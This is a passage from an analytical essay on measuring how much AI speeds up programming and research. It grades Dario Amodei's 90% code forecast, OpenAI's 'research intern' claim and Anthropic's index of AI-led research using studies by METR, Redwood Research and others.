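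The company spent $856 a month per programmer on Claude Code by April 2026, up from $42 the previous July. That is small compared with a programmer's salary, so the tool could easily pay for itself if the extra changes are valuable enough, but he and his colleagues had no data on that. They consider the company unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on use, and treat its results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

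### From more code to more software

A rise in pull requests matters to customers only if it leads to more or better software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared each programmer who adopted AI with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on their own.

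| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished versions | 1.3 |

For the same group of programmers, the estimated increase in output from AI is 180% when measured by commits but 30% when measured by releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing and deciding what to build. The arithmetic is the same as for radiologists who read scans faster. If writing code makes up 25% of the work and the other steps take as long as before, writing it ten times as fast raises output by 29%, and writing it instantly by only 33%.

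Since mid-2025, more new apps have appeared in three of the four large app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves. If the building-supplies wholesaler had an agent write a program to match its invoices, the clerk might save hours every week without affecting app downloads.

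### Putting uplift into a forecast

A forecaster who relies on programmers' impressions can easily get the wrong date. In METR's first trial, programmers thought their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so the programmers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Kokotajlo's starting uplift of 2 for the leading AI companies were too high by the same factor, the true figure would be about 1.34, and his method would predict an automated coder in January 2029 instead of May 2028. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, or whether it was ever that large at AI companies. It may well have shrunk, since programmers would easily notice an agent finishing a two-day job in an hour.

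Relying on the best available measurement would have been risky too. METR published the 19% slowdown in July 2025, using data that ended in June. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably saving programmers more time than it had a year earlier. Anyone who still quoted the slowdown as a description of current tools was therefore using a sound but outdated result. METR had warned of this possibility in the original paper, but could not have given a date after which readers should stop relying on the number.

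Comparing programmers' speed with and without AI has also become harder as AI has improved, because those who gain most from it refuse to join the group that works without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published on 30 November, instead compared two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and the newer Fable 5. Each participant used one of the models, assigned at random, and had eight working hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

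Because everyone did the same task, nobody could withhold the jobs AI helps with most. The result covers only one task, though, and one where a computer can measure success precisely. Repeating such comparisons could show how quickly uplift is growing from one model to the next, but not how much faster people work with AI than without it, which Kokotajlo's method also requires.

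## Two laboratories' forecasts about automating their own work

On 10 March 2025, while METR's first trial of programmers was under way, Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. His own company could help to fulfil the forecast.

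He expected programmers to still decide what to build, make the main design choices, fit new code into existing code and judge whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make them more productive until it could do those things too.

The deadline for the 90% forecast was 10 September 2025, and the deadline for the twelve-month statement was 10 March 2026. Nobody can grade the twelve-month statement, because "may" fits almost any probability. The 90% forecast can be graded once someone decides whose code to include and what to count as code.

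### Three readings of 90%

Amodei has assessed his own forecast at least twice. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff of Salesforce that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

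Ryan Greenblatt collected these statements that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and concluded that the forecast had probably failed. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the company's merged code, meaning code added to a shared code base, and about 90% on a minority of teams. He thought the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all code of any use was counted, including scripts run once and thrown away. He based these figures on public statements and private conversations with employees, so they are informed guesses.

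| Which code counts | Around the September 2025 deadline | Later evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Almost certainly far below 90% | One tool, Claude Code, made 4.5% of public commits on GitHub by mid-2026 | Missed |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% in October | Over 80% in May 2026 | Missed, by months |
| Any useful code at Anthropic | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | "90% or more", by the leadership's estimate | Possibly met |

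Amodei's original words suggest the first reading, since he talked about "the world" and did not mention Anthropic's own code. Nobody counts all the code in the world, but most of the programmers who wrote that they had nearly stopped coding by hand dated the change to the winter of 2025–26. They were among the keenest users, so the average programmer is very unlikely to have reached that point by September.

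The GitHub figure, from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, leaves out rival tools and private code, and it counts commits, which vary in length. If each of Claude Code's commits were ten times as long as everyone else's, its share of the lines would be 32%. The figure is therefore weak evidence about AI's total share of code, but it doesn't support the claim that AI was writing nearly everything.

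Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged at the company in May 2026, 14 months after the forecast. According to a footnote, the leadership's estimate is higher because it also counts scripts and experimental code. The footnote also gives two reasons to think the 80% is too low. The company's records miss some of Claude's work, and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. If other software generated half of the remaining 20%, Claude would have written 80 of every 90 lines that either it or a person wrote, or 89%.

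Claude may therefore have been writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code by about the middle of 2026. Greenblatt had guessed in October that it would take 9 to 15 months from the original forecast. On either estimate, the forecast was too early by a factor of about two. But Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025, so Amodei correctly predicted a very large change when it had barely begun.

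### The cost of being wrong, in bits

Amodei gave no probability. Greenblatt supposed that Amodei's median was 4.5 months, the middle of the range, and that he would have put the chance of success within six months at about 65%. That implies about a 35% chance that AI would not reach 90% in time, which is what happened if the forecast is read as being about merged code.

Under the logarithmic score, each halving of the probability given to the actual outcome lowers the score by one bit. A sceptic who had given a miss 70%, twice Amodei's 35%, would therefore have beaten him by one bit. Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail and estimated, after the outcome was known, that he would have beaten Amodei by slightly more than one bit.

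One bit is modest evidence. Someone who was equally confident in Amodei's and the sceptic's views of AI progress should now favour the sceptic's by two to one. Ten independent results of the same strength would raise the odds to about a thousand to one, but a single miss could easily be bad luck.

The size of the loss also depends on the probability that Greenblatt supplied. If Amodei had meant 90%, he would have lost to the same sceptic by 2.8 bits, and if he had meant 50%, by half a bit. Which code counts matters even more. If all useful code counts, including throwaway scripts, and AI did write 90% of it by September, Amodei's 65% beats the sceptic's 30% by 1.1 bits instead of losing by one bit.

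### Why the share of code says little about usefulness

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had made a note to revisit Amodei's forecast after a year, expecting it to look laughable. When he did, in *Claim Chowder* (13 March 2026), he thought it might well be true that AI was now writing at least 90% of all new lines of code. He offered no data. His main point was that the forecast had been too simple, because people were using AI to make apps and services that would never have existed otherwise, as well as to replace code they would have written themselves. AI's share could therefore reach 90% even if people wrote as much code as before.

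Anthropic's figures fit this description. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so about seven of every eight lines are beyond what engineers used to merge. Some of these extra lines are valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Other extra lines may be worth very little, but they raise Claude's share just as much.

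Small differences in the percentage of code written by AI can also mean large differences in the number of AI lines per human line. That ratio is 2.3 at 70%, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%, so it varies almost fourfold across Amodei's "70, 80, 90%". It roughly doubles between 98% and 99%, from 49 to 99.

The share also doesn't measure how long people spend checking, and a company can raise the share deliberately. Greenblatt points out that employees at an AI company may use its tools as much as possible to test them or learn how to use them, even on work they could do faster by hand.

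He guessed that using AI to write 90% of the code would less than double engineers' productivity. A reader objected that programmers at a good company are responsible for the quality of the code they merge, so a gain of less than fourfold would be surprising. That responsibility would keep them from merging a lot of broken code, but they could still merge a lot of working code that nobody needed much.

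In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that programmers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. It also says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR raised similar doubts about staff surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of one of Anthropic's risk reports.

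### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set itself a broader target on a livestream in October 2025. Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the same dates on the livestream.

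Reporters presented the target with different degrees of confidence. The Information called it a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expected, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* described it as something the company was aiming for. The choice of word would greatly change the forecast's score, because a person can find an outcome plausible at a probability of 30%, aim for it at 50% and expect it at 80%.

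It was also unclear what the intern had to do. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, an unofficial account of the livestream, described a system that could significantly speed up researchers' work by using massive computing power. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* described one that would run experiments, analyse data and make small scientific discoveries by itself. Neither definition is official, but they show how differently people could understand the goal.

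On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't require the system to make discoveries or to speed up research by any particular amount.

It also doesn't include a success rate, which matters a great deal for tasks of that length. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. If their success rate keeps falling with task length in the same way, they would complete about 17% of tasks that take a person three eight-hour days. A system that succeeds one time in six can sometimes do such tasks, but a human intern with that record would probably not be given many of them.

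OpenAI found that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. If that was still true in October, the agents completed fewer than 18% of all four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

Ramez Naam estimates that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, a ninetieth of three working days. This shows how far they are from being an intern whom a researcher could trust to finish a three-day project, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because the company never promised 80% success.

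OpenAI's figures are still compatible with agents that are practically useful but need a lot of supervision. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, and she spends 90 minutes describing it, redirecting the agent and checking the result. Even if the agent succeeds only 35% of the time and she does the task herself when it fails, she saves an average of 36 minutes per task.

Researchers' behaviour is better evidence. OpenAI reports that its researchers ask fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help, and that one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. People who turn to an agent when they could ask a colleague presumably find it useful. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information before the deadline that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. This is close to the right test,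 which is what someone would choose with both options available, but Brown works for the company that sells the model.

Other figures in the announcement measure effort. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for a total of 3.1 workdays for every day its researchers worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, mistakenly described this as more than three days of "research output". An agent that works all night on a failed experiment adds to the runtime but produces no research output.

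The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at customer prices. Over 21 working days, that is more than $12,600, about 15 times what the software company in He and colleagues' study spent per programmer each month. The researchers were using their employer's own computing power, so this figure is much weaker evidence that the agents were useful than it would be if a customer kept paying that much.

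OpenAI acknowledges that these numbers are hard to interpret and that research as a whole will probably speed up by less than the numbers rise. For example, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents did, and people still chose the research priorities.

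### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its research and development is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that outside evaluators placed within the company monitor this measure and others.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated from internal messages and other work records that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work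 was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

This is a better measure of automation than the share of code, because it covers work other than programming and an outside group wrote the scale. The figures describe who does the work, not how fast it goes, although Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called them the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. If the 26% refers to hours of work, and Claude's lead reduced the human time for that part to zero, the same staff could do only about 35% more. The gain from that part would be smaller because people still supervise, but AI's help with the rest of the work would add to the total gain.

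Nobody had forecast the index's 26% figure for August, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast. If Anthropic keeps the method fixed, people can now predict next year's figure and later check whether they were right.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Later in 2026, Anthropic let METR interview researchers and review internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

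The doubling is much smaller than the eightfold rise in code or the fourfold gain that employees reported. The three figures have different starting points, so the comparison is loose. But Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern on GitHub, where AI raised the amount of code far more than the number of finished releases. One reason, according to Anthropic's account, is that people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

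The doubling also may not be entirely due to AI, since extra computing power or staff can speed up development too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. He also reported METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

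Estimates of how much AI's help speeds up overall progress vary widely. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Since employees claimed a fourfold increase in output, that implies making their work about 40 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that about five times as fast would be enough. Relying on the wrong estimate would greatly change the forecast date of any milestone that depends on AI speeding up its own development.

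Readers can check very little of METR's work and have to trust its judgement instead. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on removed material. It also warned that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. That concern is reasonable, and a review by METR is still much more credible than a company's own claims.

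### When the forecaster can influence the result

Amodei and OpenAI had more control over what they were forecasting than Hinton had over radiology. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade. OpenAI's claim to have built the intern could still be true, but this control reduces how much a reader can learn from it.

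Suppose a company that forecasts well reaches 80% of its targets, one that forecasts badly reaches 40%, and an outside judge decides whether each target was met. A success is then twice as likely for the good forecaster as for the bad one, so it provides one bit of evidence that a company forecasts well. If the companies judge themselves instead, and the bad forecaster can choose definitions that let it announce success 70% of the time, an announcement provides log₂(0.80/0.70), or about 0.2 bits.

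A laboratory can also influence whether forecasts about its own work come true. According to AI Productivity, which cites MIT Technology Review, OpenAI refocused its research around building an automated researcher. A company that announces a date and then moves staff and computing power to the project is partly keeping a promise. Success shows that it can deliver, but not that it could have predicted the same progress elsewhere. If it misses the target despite this control, the miss is stronger evidence of over-optimism than an outsider's miss would be. That counts against Amodei's forecast on the merged-code reading, since Anthropic could encourage its own staff to use Claude as much as they liked.

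Both companies also benefit when people believe that AI is progressing fast. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR made its assessment. Greenblatt was less concerned about Amodei's aggressive forecast than about his calling it "absolutely true" and leaving journalists to repeat this without the qualification that followed. But a company may also prefer a low estimate of how much AI speeds up its research if a high one would alarm regulators or trigger its own safety rules.

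Gear Live would judge OpenAI by whether better models arrive faster than before. Release dates are at least public, but more computing power could also speed up releases, and caution could slow them. OpenAI paused some of its training for safety reasons in the summer of 2026.

### What insiders know

The best defence of these forecasts is that the forecasters had information that outsiders lacked. In March 2025, Amodei knew which models were coming and how his engineers were using Claude Code, which had been public for about two weeks. He correctly named programming as the area where AI was making the most progress. Gruber, following the news from outside, had expected the forecast to look ridiculous a year later.

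Inside knowledge helped Amodei predict the direction of progress much more than its timing. Greenblatt, who didn't work at Anthropic, was right that AI would not write 90% of the company's merged code within six months. Amodei later told Patel that AI's underlying progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted the specific direction of code. An error of a year or two is small in a forecast about the next decade, but it is several times as long as the period he gave for AI to reach 90%.

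Both companies deserve credit for naming dates. If Amodei had said only that AI would soon write a lot of code, nobody could have shown that his forecast was too early. At the same event he made a much larger forecast, saying he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work that people can do remotely. Critics can score that forecast between March 2027 and March 2029, although they will have to agree on what counts as matching a Nobel Prize winner. OpenAI published the share of tasks that needed human help, the figure its critics found most useful.

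Greenblatt worried that his criticism might discourage executives from making specific predictions, and he made a point of praising the practice. He wants companies to forecast 3 to 12 months ahead, with clear rules for judging the outcome, and to predict things that matter more than lines of code, such as which engineering tasks AI will do by itself and how much faster it will make their engineers. OpenAI could still set such rules for its automated researcher, which is due in March 2028, by specifying how long the projects will be, how often the system must succeed, how much help it may have and who outside the company will check the results.
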